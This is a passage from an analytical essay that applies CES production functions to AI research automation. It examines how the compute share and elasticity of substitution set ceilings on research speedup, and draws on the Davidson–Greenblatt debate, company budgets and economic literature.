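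Nerlove replied that the elasticity could matter much more over long periods, or when one input grew much faster than the other. The AI research thought experiment is an extreme case, since labour grows without bound while compute stays fixed. The correction is proportional to the square of ln L, so it is four times as large at 100 times the labour as at 10 times. With s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, the CES speedup is about 10 per cent below the Cobb-Douglas one at seven times the labour. With ρ = −0.01, the gap reaches 10 per cent only at about 7,700 times the labour.

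The two functions can also agree by coincidence. From the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output, Kwa calculates that researchers' total output rose 2.83-fold under Cobb-Douglas, and between 2.75-fold and 2.91-fold for any σ from 0.5 to 2. The range is narrow because the correction in Kwa's calculation disappears when code output rises about 7.4-fold. The range is much wider if the calculation starts from coding speed instead of the amount of code. If AI made coding 23 times faster per hour, total output would rise 4.8-fold under Cobb-Douglas but only 2.75-fold with a σ of 0.5.

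Assuming an infinite input exaggerates the difference between production functions. A lecture summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance (2026) describes work by Jones and Tonetti, who model the economy as a CES combination of complementary tasks. In their model, infinite productivity in today's software tasks would raise GDP by only about 2 per cent, whereas in a Cobb-Douglas model it would make GDP infinite, even if software had a tiny weight.

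The two models are harder to tell apart when the increase is finite. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive. He attributes this to "weak links", the tasks that computers have not sped up. But a Cobb-Douglas function with an exponent of 0.05 on transistors would also predict only a 2.5-fold gain, so the example is consistent with Cobb-Douglas as long as the exponent is small.

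### Do values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 hardly differ?

The table shows that they stay close only for roughly the first tenfold increase in labour, whereas Davidson says they hardly differ until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. That statement would be fair for values between −0.01 and 0, whose results differ by at most 15 per cent over the whole range.

The gap between ρ = −0.2 and ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) looks even larger when measured by the labour needed to reach a given speed. To make research ten times faster, a laboratory would need 100 times its present labour under Cobb-Douglas and about 800 times if ρ were −0.2. A 20-fold speedup would require 400 times the labour under Cobb-Douglas and about 108,000 times if ρ were −0.2, and a 30-fold speedup would require 900 times and 2.7 billion times.

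This affects Davidson's broader argument less than the statement itself. He wanted to show that compute need not prevent a large acceleration early on, and even with ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research ten times faster. But forecasts of how quickly AI would improve after that increase would differ by a factor of three between the two ends of his range.

A model without a ceiling can predict a smaller speedup than a model with one. With s = 0.7, a Cobb-Douglas function gives a speedup of 7.9 from 1,000 times the labour, compared with 10.4 for a function with ρ = −0.2 and s = 0.5. The Cobb-Douglas speedup eventually becomes the larger of the two, and at 100,000 times the labour it is 32, compared with 20.

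### When labour can replace compute entirely

If σ is above 1, ρ is positive and research does not need both inputs. With σ = 2 and s = 0.5, a laboratory that lost all its compute would still progress at a quarter of its present pace, and four times the labour would restore the original pace. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* states the general result that extra labour can make up for any loss of compute when ρ is positive. In the Cobb-Douglas case, enough labour can make up for any partial loss of compute, but research stops if compute falls to zero.

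Considering a loss of compute lets us compare the cases without imagining infinite labour. Suppose s = 0.5 and a laboratory loses half its research chips. To keep its present pace, it would need 1.7 times as much labour if σ is 2, twice as much under Cobb-Douglas, and 2.2 times as much if ρ is −0.2. Under Amdahl's law, even unlimited labour would only just make up for the loss, and in the Leontief case no amount of labour would help. If ρ is −0.2, no amount of labour could restore the present pace after a loss of more than about 97 per cent of the chips.

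One of the two specifications that Whitfill and Wu estimated gives a σ above 1, which may seem implausible for a field that depends so heavily on experiments. The other puts σ near zero. Davidson tentatively credits Greenblatt with an argument that labour can, in principle, replace compute. Training a neural network is a long series of calculations, so infinitely many AI workers could do the arithmetic in their heads and simulate any experiment without using research chips. If so, ρ cannot stay negative in the absolute limit, and there is strictly no ceiling on the speedup.

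Davidson calls this a toy example and does not think it feasible. AI workers run on chips, and a language model that multiplies two numbers by reasoning about them uses vastly more computation than a chip that multiplies them directly. A company with enough computing power to do this would use it to run the experiment instead.

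## How sensitive is the ceiling to the share parameter?

Davidson sets the compute share s at 0.5 throughout his note and describes it as less important for his purposes than ρ. Most of the examples so far also use 0.5. But published figures and modelling assumptions would put s anywhere from 0.2 to 1. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is about 3,100 if s is 0.2 and 1 if s is 1.

### How far a change in s moves the ceiling

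Taking logarithms of M = s^(1/ρ) gives, for negative ρ,

ln M = −(1/|ρ|)·ln s

A 1 per cent rise in the share parameter s, such as from 0.5 to 0.505, lowers the ceiling M by about 1/|ρ| per cent. That is 2.5 per cent if ρ is −0.4, 5 per cent if ρ is −0.2 and 10 per cent if ρ is −0.1. A rise of a full percentage point, from 0.50 to 0.51, lowers the ceiling from 32 to 29 if ρ is −0.2.

Larger changes in s have dramatic effects:

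| Compute share s | Ceiling at ρ = −1 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 20 | 411 | 169,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 35 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.9 |

With ρ fixed at −0.2, unlimited labour could make research six times or 400 times faster, depending on s. If s is 0.9, the ceiling stays below 3 for every ρ in the table, so the elasticity of substitution makes little difference to it.

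Reducing |ρ| by 1 per cent raises the ceiling M by about ln M per cent, where ln M = ln(1/s)/|ρ|. Reducing the share parameter s by 1 per cent raises M by about 1/|ρ| per cent. M is therefore more sensitive to s than to ρ when ln(1/s) is below 1, which is when s is above about 0.37. At s = 0.5 and ρ = −0.2, M rises by about 5 per cent if s is reduced by 1 per cent, and by about 3.5 per cent if |ρ| is.

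Davidson had good reasons to concentrate on ρ. Its sign determines whether there is a ceiling, and the economic estimates he cites run from −1.2 to −0.15, an eightfold range. With the share parameter s at 0.5, those estimates give ceilings from about 2 to 100. But s is uncertain too, and moving it from 0.5 to 0.35 at ρ = −0.2 raises the ceiling by about the same factor as halving |ρ| from 0.4 to 0.2 at s = 0.5.

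Using 0.5 is also risky when s is unknown. Suppose ρ is −0.2 and s is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The ceiling is then either about 6 or about 411, and the average of the two is 209. Using the average value of s, 0.5, gives a ceiling of 32. Neither 209 nor 32 is close to either possible ceiling.

### The share matters from the start

One could defend Davidson's remark by pointing out that he cared mostly about the early stages of an acceleration, when research is far below its ceiling. In fact s matters even more there, relative to ρ. The first 1 per cent of extra labour raises the pace by 1 − s per cent whatever ρ is, and ρ becomes important only as labour pulls far ahead of compute. These are the speedups for ρ = −0.2:

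| Compute share s | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 41 | 144 | 411 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.7 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

With ten times the labour, lowering the share parameter s from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the speedup from 1.8 to 4.5. Increasing ρ from −0.4 to 0, with s at 0.5, raises it only from 2.4 to 3.2. With a thousand times the labour, the same change in s multiplies the speedup by 11, and the same change in ρ multiplies it by about 6.5.

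A higher compute share, s, weakens Davidson's case that compute bottlenecks would not prevent a large early acceleration. With ρ = −0.2, a thousandfold increase in labour makes research ten times faster if s = 0.5, but less than four times faster if s = 0.7. Most of the gain at s = 0.7 comes from the first hundredfold increase in labour.

### What s measures

The compute share, s, is the output elasticity of compute at the baseline. Davidson says his α can also be read as a fraction of tasks, but it is unclear what it would mean for chips to perform 50 per cent of AI research tasks. An experiment could at least measure the elasticity. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they achieve. The result would be close to s, although giving one researcher more chips than colleagues is not quite the same as giving a whole laboratory more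 chips.

In the meantime, economists can infer s from what laboratories spend. Suppose the last million dollars that a laboratory spends on compute adds more to its progress than the last million it spends on staff. The laboratory could then go faster at no extra cost by moving money from staff to compute. If it minimises its costs, it will keep moving money until the last dollar buys the same amount of progress either way. Writing r for the price of a unit of compute and w for the wage,

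(∂Y/∂K)/r = (∂Y/∂L)/w

Rearranging this shows that the ratio of the two output elasticities equals the ratio of the two bills, rK/(wL). With constant returns to scale the elasticities add up to 1, so

s = rK/(rK + wL)

The right-hand side is the share of research spending that goes to compute. This share generally changes with the mix of labour and compute.

Davidson defended his 0.5 with a similar argument, though he did not derive it from budgets. AI companies pay very high salaries for the best researchers, which suggests that more talent would help a lot, and researchers keep asking for more chips, which suggests the same about compute. This is a fair argument against values of s near 0 or 1, but it is too imprecise to distinguish 0.3 from 0.7.

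### OpenAI's budget for 2024

According to the press reports that Ho and Whitfill use, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute's share of the total, s, is 0.59. At ρ = −0.2, this gives a ceiling of 14, less than half the ceiling of 32 at s = 0.5.

Both dollar figures are incomplete. According to Epoch AI, the reports split OpenAI's 2024 compute for research and development into $3 billion of "compute to train models" and $1 billion of "research compute amortization", and it is unclear what this division means. (Amortisation spreads a cost over several years.) The share of 0.59 counts only the $1 billion. But a commenter on Whitfill and Wu's article pointed out that $3 billion would have paid for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, so much of the "training" was probably experimental. Denain and Wu of Epoch AI attribute only about $500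 million of a $5 billion total to final training runs. If the other $4.5 billion all counts as research compute, s is much higher than 0.59.

The salary figure leaves out company stock, which is a large part of AI researchers' pay. Whitfill and Wu assume that salary is 40 per cent of total pay at the companies they study. If that was true of OpenAI, its staff cost about $1.75 billion, and s is lower than 0.59 unless the compute figure also changes.

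| Cost of staff | Research compute | Compute share s | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.7 billion (salaries only) | $1 billion | 0.59 | 14 |
| $1.75 billion (with shares) | $1 billion | 0.36 | 157 |
| $0.7 billion (salaries only) | $4.5 billion | 0.87 | 2.1 |
| $1.75 billion (with shares) | $4.5 billion | 0.72 | 5.2 |

Depending on the accounting, one company's spending in one year therefore gives ceilings from 2 to 157. The last row is the most defensible because it corrects both omissions. It still counts staff who sell or support products, and excluding them would raise s further. Ho and Whitfill made similar adjustments, counting only research staff, including pay in shares and using a broader measure of research spending. They arrived at an s of about 0.75, which gives a ceiling of 4.2. Their central estimate of 0.67 is the midpoint between 0.75 and the simple figure of 0.59,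 and it gives a ceiling of 7.4.

### When the spending share is not s

Even with perfect accounts, compute's share of spending would equal s only if the company could buy as much of each input as it wanted at the going price. AI companies often cannot get all the chips they would like. Such a company would gain more from an extra dollar of compute than from an extra dollar of salary, so its spending share understates s. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on compute. If an extra dollar of compute was worth twice as much to it as an extra dollar of salary, s was 0.74 and the ceiling is 4.5.

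The opposite error is also possible, because managers can absorb only so many new people in a year and good candidates may be scarcer than their salaries suggest. If an extra dollar spent on staff was worth twice as much as an extra dollar spent on compute, s was 0.42 and the ceiling is 80.

There are other reasons to distrust the prices. Some compute comes from partnerships, such as Amazon's investment in Anthropic, and may not be sold at market rates. A company might also spend money on things that have little to do with how fast research goes this year, such as chips for future research or future customers, or a famous researcher hired partly to impress investors.

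A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's article guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would make its research 1.5 times faster, while doubling its chips would make it only 1.18 times faster. Those guesses correspond to output elasticities of about 0.58 and 0.24. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give an s of 0.29 and a ceiling of about 490 at ρ = −0.2. But the commenter also put Anthropic's wage bill at only 0.28 of its spending on research compute, which implies an s of 0.78 and a ceiling of 3.4. On these numbers, Anthropic could have got about nine times as much progress from a dollar spent on staff as from a dollar spent on chips. It seems unlikely that a company would pass up so large a gain for long, so the guesses are probably off. Even if most of the gap between the two values of s is error, the rest could change the ceiling several times over.

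Losses from working in parallel also affect the estimate of s. Suppose extra researchers get in one another's way but extra chips do not, so that effective labour is L^η with η below 1. The laboratory will then hire fewer people, and its ratio of compute spending to staff spending will be s/[η·(1 − s)] instead of s/(1 − s). If η is 0.5, compute's 0.59 share of OpenAI's spending corresponds to an s of 0.42 and a ceiling of 80. As before, such losses do not change the formula for the ceiling.

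In Whitfill and Wu's model, the losses apply to total research effort, so they affect both inputs equally and the spending share still equals s. But s is then the elasticity of research effort with respect to compute, and the elasticity of the pace of research is λ·s. If λ is 0.5 and s is 0.59, 1 per cent more compute would speed up research by only about 0.3 per cent.

### Elasticities that researchers have proposed

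The exponent of 0.45 on compute that Kwa attributes to Greenblatt comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. The figure is a judgement, not based on budget data. The article also calls exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 "somewhat plausible", and limits the formula to increases of less than 30-fold. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 411 if s is 0.3, 54 if s is 0.45, and 5.9 if s is 0.7. Greenblatt does not predict these ceilings himself, because he thinks AI research is closer to the Cobb-Douglas case, which has no ceiling.

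Even without a ceiling, the exponent makes a large difference. Redwood Research attributes about two thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Doubling the overall rate of progress through extra labour alone would therefore require algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. With an exponent of 0.45 on compute, employees would have to work about 5.3 times as fast to achieve this, compared with 3.7 times for an exponent of 0.3 and about 21 times for 0.7. Kwa also uses 0.45, estimating that tripling compute each year raises effective research input about 1.6-fold a year. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 would give 1.4-fold and 2.2-fold.

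Anthropic's documentation for Mythos Preview points to a higher s. The company mentioned a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If both figures refer to how fast employees work, and two thirds of progress comes from algorithms, then a 40-fold gain makes algorithmic research 2.5 times faster. That implies an s of about 0.75 under Cobb-Douglas, or 0.68 if ρ is −0.2. This is weak evidence, because Redwood Research doubts that the fourfold gain, which came from a staff survey, measures working speed at all.

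Greenblatt's 0.45 and the higher compute share in OpenAI's budget need not contradict each other. His formula describes making existing employees faster, whereas a salary budget buys more employees, and Redwood Research considers extra people much less useful than extra speed. If doubling the staff were worth about as much as making everyone 1.5 times as fast, a cost-minimising laboratory with s at 0.45 would spend 59 per cent of its research budget on compute. For AI researchers, who could be faster and more capable as well as more numerous, the lower s may be more relevant.

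Douglas and Verstyuk's much lower exponent of 0.20 would put the ceiling at about 3,100 for ρ = −0.2. They think the true value might be even lower, because their method attributes everything except payroll, including energy, to capital. For today's AI companies, however, 0.20 is almost certainly too low. It comes from the accounts of American research organisations of every kind, most of which need far less computing than AI companies do. These accounts also measure value added, which excludes services bought from other companies, such as rented computing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI owned hardly any of its AI compute in 2024, so a calculation of this kind would leave out nearly all of the company's compute bill.

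At the other end, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats compute for experiments as the only input to algorithmic progress. In the CES formula this means s = 1, so the ceiling is 1 and extra researchers give no speedup. The paper makes this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it simplifies the link between compute growth and AI capabilities. That may be reasonable for a forecast in which labour and compute grow together, but a thought experiment about unlimited labour has to give labour some weight.

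| Source of the value | Compute share s | Ceiling at ρ = −0.4 | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Verstyuk | 0.20 | 56 | 3,125 |
| Redwood Research, low | 0.30 | 20 | 411 |
| Redwood Research, central | 0.45 | 7.4 | 54 |
| Davidson | 0.50 | 5.7 | 32 |
| OpenAI's salaries and research compute | 0.59 | 3.8 | 14 |
| Ho and Whitfill, central | 0.67 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Redwood Research, high | 0.70 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
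| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Excluding the two extremes, estimates of s are roughly 0.6 to 0.75 from the budget figures and closer to 0.45 from Greenblatt's judgement. Davidson's 0.5 is within the plausible range, but the budget figures suggest a higher value and therefore a lower ceiling.

Combining a high s with a ρ close to zero implies a very high ceiling for unlimited compute with today's staff. That ceiling is (1 − s)^(1/ρ), which rises with s. With s = 0.7 and ρ = −0.2, unlimited researchers would make progress only 5.9 times faster, but unlimited compute would make it 411 times faster. A reader who finds 411 implausible has reason to use a lower s or a more negative ρ.

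### Which way s has moved since 2024

For 2025, Epoch AI gives figures for Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The compute column includes final training runs.

| Company and period | R&D compute | Staff | Compute share | Ceiling at ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.9 billion, including other costs | 0.59 | 15 |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $48 million | 0.75 | 4.3 |
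| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $72 million | 0.72 | 5.3 |

The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026, and their figures include stock-based pay. If final training runs took the fractions of their compute that Denain and Wu found, 23 per cent at MiniMax and 12 per cent at Z.ai, the share parameter falls to about 0.69 at both companies, close to the 0.72 from OpenAI's corrected budget for 2024. The ceiling is then a little over 6.

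Anthropic's compute share of 0.59 matches the simplest calculation for OpenAI only by coincidence. It is based on press reports of Anthropic's projections, and Epoch AI got the $2.9 billion staff figure by subtracting the two compute bills from total expenses. Some of that money must have gone on things other than staff, and some of the staff did no research, so the true compute share could well be higher. Excluding final training runs would lower it.

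Comparing different companies in different years cannot show a trend, so growth rates within one company are more informative. Ho and Whitfill estimate that from late 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, while its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Compute's share of spending must therefore have risen unless pay per employee grew by more than about 60% a year. That is possible at a company that pays largely in shares and whose valuation is rising fast, but it seems unlikely.

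Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute budget for all uses would roughly triple in 2026. If research compute also tripled while staff costs doubled, compute's share would rise from 0.59 to 0.68, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would fall from 14 to 6.8.

OpenAI's total research spending jumped to $8.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to 张 (2026) in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. At that rate, a year of research would cost about as much as everything the company spent in 2025, which Zitron (2026) reported from audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. But the $8.6 billion figure doesn't separate spending on chips from spending on pay.

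Long-term contracts are evidence about spending on compute but not on pay. 张 puts OpenAI's irrevocable commitments to buy computing at about $665 billion through 2030, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Much of this capacity will serve customers. Still, s would have fallen since 2024 only if the cost of research staff had grown faster than spending on research compute, which the growth rates make unlikely. It has more probably risen, which would put the ceiling from today's baseline below the one implied by the 2024 figures for the same ρ.

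## Does the ceiling depend on where the baseline is set?

The ceiling M is a multiple of the pace at the baseline, so it changes whenever the baseline mix of labour and compute changes, even if ρ stays the same. Ryan Greenblatt made this point in a reply to Davidson's note for Forethought. He imagined an AI company with all of today's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who is as capable as the median employee but thinks ten times more slowly. Bob could conclude from the same formula, with ρ = −0.4, that billions of superintelligent colleagues would make his research only a few times faster. But real laboratories, staffed by ordinary people, already do research far more than a few times faster than Bob would.

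Greenblatt also described the reverse case, in which a company has today's staff but its only computing power is a man with an abacus who does one calculation every ten seconds. Because the formula treats its two inputs alike, the staff could wrongly conclude from it that a chip doing a million billion calculations a second would hardly help them. Greenblatt objected that Davidson had assumed how much an extra researcher or an extra chip is worth today. He thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if the two were in balance, given how much faster compute has grown than labour.

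Davidson agreed that he had made such an assumption and defended it. Setting s at 0.5 reflects the judgement that neither input is especially scarce today. That judgement would be false in Bob's world, where Bob can't use the chips he already has, so his company would pay almost nothing for more. It would also be false in the abacus world, where another AI researcher would be worth almost nothing.

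### Recalculating the share

The algebra supports something in each position. Suppose labour changes from 1 to L₁ while compute stays at 1, and the pace becomes Y₁. Now measure everything against the new mix, writing ℓ for L/L₁ and y for Y/Y₁. Dividing the formula for Y^ρ by the one for Y₁^ρ gives

y^ρ = s′ + (1 − s′)·ℓ^ρ, where s′ = s/[s + (1 − s)·L₁^ρ]

This is the same CES formula, with the same ρ but a new compute share s′. The new ceiling is s′^(1/ρ), which equals M/Y₁. The ceiling has therefore changed only because the starting point has moved, while the fastest possible pace on these chips is the same.

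If today's laboratory has 1,000 researchers, replacing them with Bob cuts labour by a factor of 10,000. With ρ = −0.4 and s = 0.5, L₁^ρ is about 40, so s′ is about 0.025. Bob works at about 1/1,880 of the present pace, and his ceiling is about 10,600. A factor of 1,880 of that is catching up with today's laboratory, and the remaining factor of 5.7 is the ceiling Davidson calculated.

| Labour relative to today | Compute share s′ | Pace relative to today | Remaining ceiling |
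|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 0.025 | 0.0005 | 10,600 |
| 1/100 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 145 |
| 1/10 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 23 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 3.9 | 1.4 |

Greenblatt is right that ρ alone does not determine a ceiling, and that an s of 0.5 for one laboratory cannot be assumed for another. But Bob's mistake is using our share instead of his own. With the correct share, the formula no longer gives him an absurd answer, as Davidson said. The abacus case works out the same way. Compared with one modern chip, the company has 10^16 times less compute, and the formula gives a ceiling of about 1.000001 for unlimited researchers and 10^16 for unlimited chips.

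The accounts of Bob's company would be a poor guide to his share, because there is nobody else to hire. Suppose today's laboratory spends equally on staff and chips. If Bob earned an ordinary salary and his company kept all the chips, 99.9 per cent of its spending would go on compute, even though s′ is 0.025.

If compute changes as well as labour, the ratio L/K replaces L₁ in the formula for s′. A laboratory that doubles both inputs keeps the same share and ceiling. If AI tools instead quadruple its effective labour on the same chips, its research goes 1.8 times faster and its remaining ceiling falls from 5.7 to 3.1, so an estimate of the ceiling should state the date of its baseline.

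### Normalised CES functions

Economists ran into this problem long before the AI debate. An elasticity of substitution describes how inputs trade off at a particular point. Klump, McAdam and Willman (2004), in *Factor Substitution and Factor Augmenting Technical Progress in the US*, explain that CES functions differing only in their elasticity therefore need a common reference point, with fixed values for output, the ratio of the inputs and their shares of income. They credit the idea to de La Grandville's *In Quest of the Slutsky Diamond* (1989). A CES function with such a reference point is called normalised, and the formula with K = L = Y = 1 at the baseline is one example.

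Without normalisation, the weights in the formula depend on the units used to measure the inputs. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) gives the example of a goldsmith who uses 100 grams of gold, at $40 a gram, for each month of skilled labour, at $4,000 a month. Gold is half the cost, but if ρ is −0.5, its weight in the un-normalised formula is 0.91 when the goldsmith measures it in grams and 0.01 when he measures it in tonnes.

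The same thing would happen in an AI laboratory. For one with 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips, the CES formula with equal weights and ρ = −0.4 gives an elasticity of output with respect to compute of 0.14, which implies a ceiling of 145. If the chips are counted in thousands, the elasticity is 0.72 and the ceiling is 2.3. Davidson avoids this by starting from L = K, so his 0.5 is a claim about today's laboratories and doesn't depend on the units.

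The baseline need not be the present. Klump and colleagues use averages over the whole period for their estimates of the American economy, so that cyclical swings cancel out. That makes sense for estimating an elasticity, but the present mix of labour and compute is the obvious choice for asking how much faster research could go than it does now.

De La Grandville also showed that output rises with the elasticity of substitution, so from a shared baseline, a lower elasticity reduces output whether labour goes up or down. Bob's laboratory runs at 1/100 of today's pace under Cobb-Douglas (ρ = 0) but at 1/1,880 if ρ is −0.4. Someone who believes in a low ceiling should therefore expect a laboratory that lost most of its researchers to slow down enormously.

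### Slow companies and slow aliens

Greenblatt later developed the Bob argument in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, which introduced the automated company with 2,500 times the labour of an ordinary one. The automated company has a counterpart, SlowCorp, with the same total compute as the ordinary company but a fifth of the staff, a fiftieth of the time and no researchers above the median. Greenblatt guesses that the ordinary company would need at most a tenth of its own time to match SlowCorp's progress. He argues that, by symmetry, the automated company should be at least ten times faster than the ordinary one, and his best guess is 20 times.

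Ignoring differences in talent, SlowCorp has 250 times less labour than the ordinary company. Greenblatt's guesses of 10 and 20 then correspond to labour exponents of 0.42 and 0.38 in a Cobb-Douglas function. These are similar, so he is close to assuming that form. With ρ = −0.4 and s = 0.5, the ordinary company would be 57 times faster than SlowCorp, but the automated company would be only 5.1 times faster than the ordinary one. A large speedup from SlowCorp to the ordinary company is therefore not evidence against labour and compute being complements, which would, if anything, make that speedup larger.

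Greenblatt considers this reply using the example of a wheat farm. With 100 times less water, the farm would grow much less wheat, but with 100 times more, it would grow hardly any extra. He doubts that AI research resembles the farm, partly because there is no reason why human researchers should be exactly as fast and clever as they need to be to make full use of their chips. Aliens who had our compute but thought 50 times more slowly, and whose researchers were only as good as our median, could use the same argument to conclude wrongly that they were near the limit.

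The aliens could find out by trying an extra chip, though, since it would do much less for them than for us. Again leaving talent aside, with ρ = −0.4 their compute share would be 0.17 and their ceiling about 80. Davidson made a similar point about a company of aliens ten times slower than us, saying that they would not ask for more compute, whereas our researchers do. But he also found it implausible that compute would be useless to them, since they could at least automate the search over network designs or run every experiment at large scale. The formula is consistent with this, since the compute share is still 0.28 at a tenth of today's labour.

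The balance between the inputs is also less of a coincidence than Greenblatt suggests. With ρ = −0.4, the ratio of compute to labour must rise a thousandfold for compute's share to fall from 0.8 to 0.2. If that ratio grew a hundred-thousandfold over 13 years, as one reading of Greenblatt's own figures implies, the share would stay between those values for about eight years. The balance would be a striking coincidence only if the inputs were much stronger complements. With ρ = −4, the share would fall that far when the ratio doubled, which would take about nine months.

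### What the record since 2012 implies

The historical version of the objection is harder to answer. Greenblatt estimates that compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. He estimates that labour grew by three, perhaps four, orders of magnitude, and by less after adjusting for quality and for people getting in one another's way.

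If ρ = −0.4 and s = 0.5 today, and labour has grown a thousandfold since 2012, then there was 100,000 times as much labour per unit of compute in 2012 as there is now. Raising 100,000 to the power −0.4 gives 0.01, so compute's share in 2012 was 1/1.01, or 99 per cent, and the ceiling was 1.01^2.5, or 1.03. Unlimited superintelligent researchers would therefore have sped up AI research by about 3 per cent in 2012. If labour has instead grown ten-thousandfold, the speedup would have been 6 per cent.

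It is hard to believe that researchers mattered so little in 2012, because a laboratory minimising its costs would then have spent 99 times as much on chips as on people. AlexNet's three researchers trained it on two consumer graphics cards, which cost far less than their time. In defence of the low figure, AlexNet relied on an idea from the 1980s that needed more data and faster chips. That shows compute was important in 2012, but it does not justify giving compute a weight of 99 per cent.

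The result is weaker but still holds when ρ is closer to zero. At ρ = −0.2, the 2012 ceiling is 1.6. If unlimited researchers could have made AI research at least ten times faster in 2012, and s is 0.5 today, then ρ must be above about −0.11, which puts today's ceiling above 500.

The other way to resolve this is to drop the assumption that compute's share, s, is 0.5 today. If the inputs were in balance in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, s has since fallen to 0.01, and the ceiling from today's baseline is about 100,000. Greenblatt calls this a kind of compute overhang, in which companies have added chips faster than people to use them. But it conflicts with the companies' budgets, which give estimates of s from about 0.6 to 0.75.

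### Did falling prices cause the change?

One reply is that the ratio of compute to labour was bound to rise, because compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. Poleg charts the two prices from 2010 to 2025 in *The Price of Compute Collapsed. The Price of Labor Didn’t*, but warns that a unit of computing and a unit of work are not equivalent. Unless the inputs are perfect complements, companies will respond to this change by buying more compute per researcher. The strength of their response reveals the elasticity, and Whitfill and Wu estimate this relationship.

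The reply is correct, but a ρ of −0.4, which corresponds to a σ of 0.71, still does not fit the growth of compute relative to labour. At that elasticity, the price of labour relative to compute would have to rise ten-million-fold for the ratio of compute to labour to rise 100,000-fold. If the price of computing halved every two years and researchers' pay rose tenfold, the relative price rose about 900-fold in 13 years, and the ratio should have risen only about 130-fold. Chips that calculate at lower precision have made AI computing cheaper than this, but not by a further factor of 10,000. On these rough numbers, a 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold rise in the ratio implies a σ of about 1.4 to 1.7, which would make compute and labour substitutes.

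Whitfill and Wu reach the same conclusion for raw compute, with an even higher σ of 2.58. However, they had no direct figures for research compute at most companies and assumed it was always a third of training compute, so they largely measured the growth of training runs.

Company budgets support the same conclusion. If compute and labour are complements, companies should spend a shrinking fraction of their money on compute as it gets cheaper, and Greenblatt thinks this prediction is plainly false. OpenAI's compute spending has grown faster than its staff. Rogelberg (2026), in *The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees*, reports that Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, said in April 2026 that compute cost far more than employees. Nvidia sells chips, and Catanzaro was comparing the cost of AI with that of human workers, so his remark is weak evidence about experiments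 in particular.

Macroeconomists face a similar puzzle. In rich countries, capital per worker has risen for generations while the shares of income going to capital and labour have stayed roughly stable. As Klump and colleagues explain, an elasticity below 1 fits that record only if technical progress works entirely by making labour more effective. Better programming tools have made AI researchers more effective, but to match the growth in compute since 2012, each researcher would have had to become 10,000 to 100,000 times more effective. Diminishing returns to compute could close part of the gap. If effective compute were the square root of actual compute, eight orders of magnitude of growth in actual compute would count as four.

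### Counting experiments instead of chips

Davidson found the historical objection to the simple formula "pretty compelling", and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. But he thought the objection was much weaker if the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, each using a set fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the compute of the largest current training run. That number has grown far less than compute. Davidson guessed that it fell a little over the past decade, because companies expanded their largest training runs faster than their total stock of chips. He estimated that effective labour grew about tenfold over the same decade.

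If the number of experiments has stayed constant, labour has grown tenfold over ten years and s = 0.5 today, then the share of experiments ten years ago was 0.28 and the ceiling was 23. Neither figure is absurd. This version also explains the budgets, since a company whose training runs keep growing has to buy more chips every year to run the same number of near-frontier experiments. However, the evidence that this number is constant is weak. Whitfill and Wu cannot check it, because they assume a fixed ratio of research compute to training compute, which makes the number constant.

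Greenblatt suggested another way the ceiling could be low today without implying that researchers were nearly useless in 2012. More compute might always speed up research, while extra labour multiplies the pace by a factor whose limit hardly depends on compute. For example, Y could be K^a·g(L), with a positive and g(L) levelling off at some value G. The ceiling is then G/g(L), whatever the amount of compute. Because the field was smaller in 2012, g(L) was lower, and unlimited researchers would have sped up research more than they would today.

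In such a model, if compute and labour grow in step, further labour eventually has no value. Greenblatt called this "somewhat crazy". Davidson found it less strange. He thought there might be a point past which researchers learn nothing from very small experiments and cannot design the larger ones any better, but he doubted that research would reach it before a tenfold speedup.

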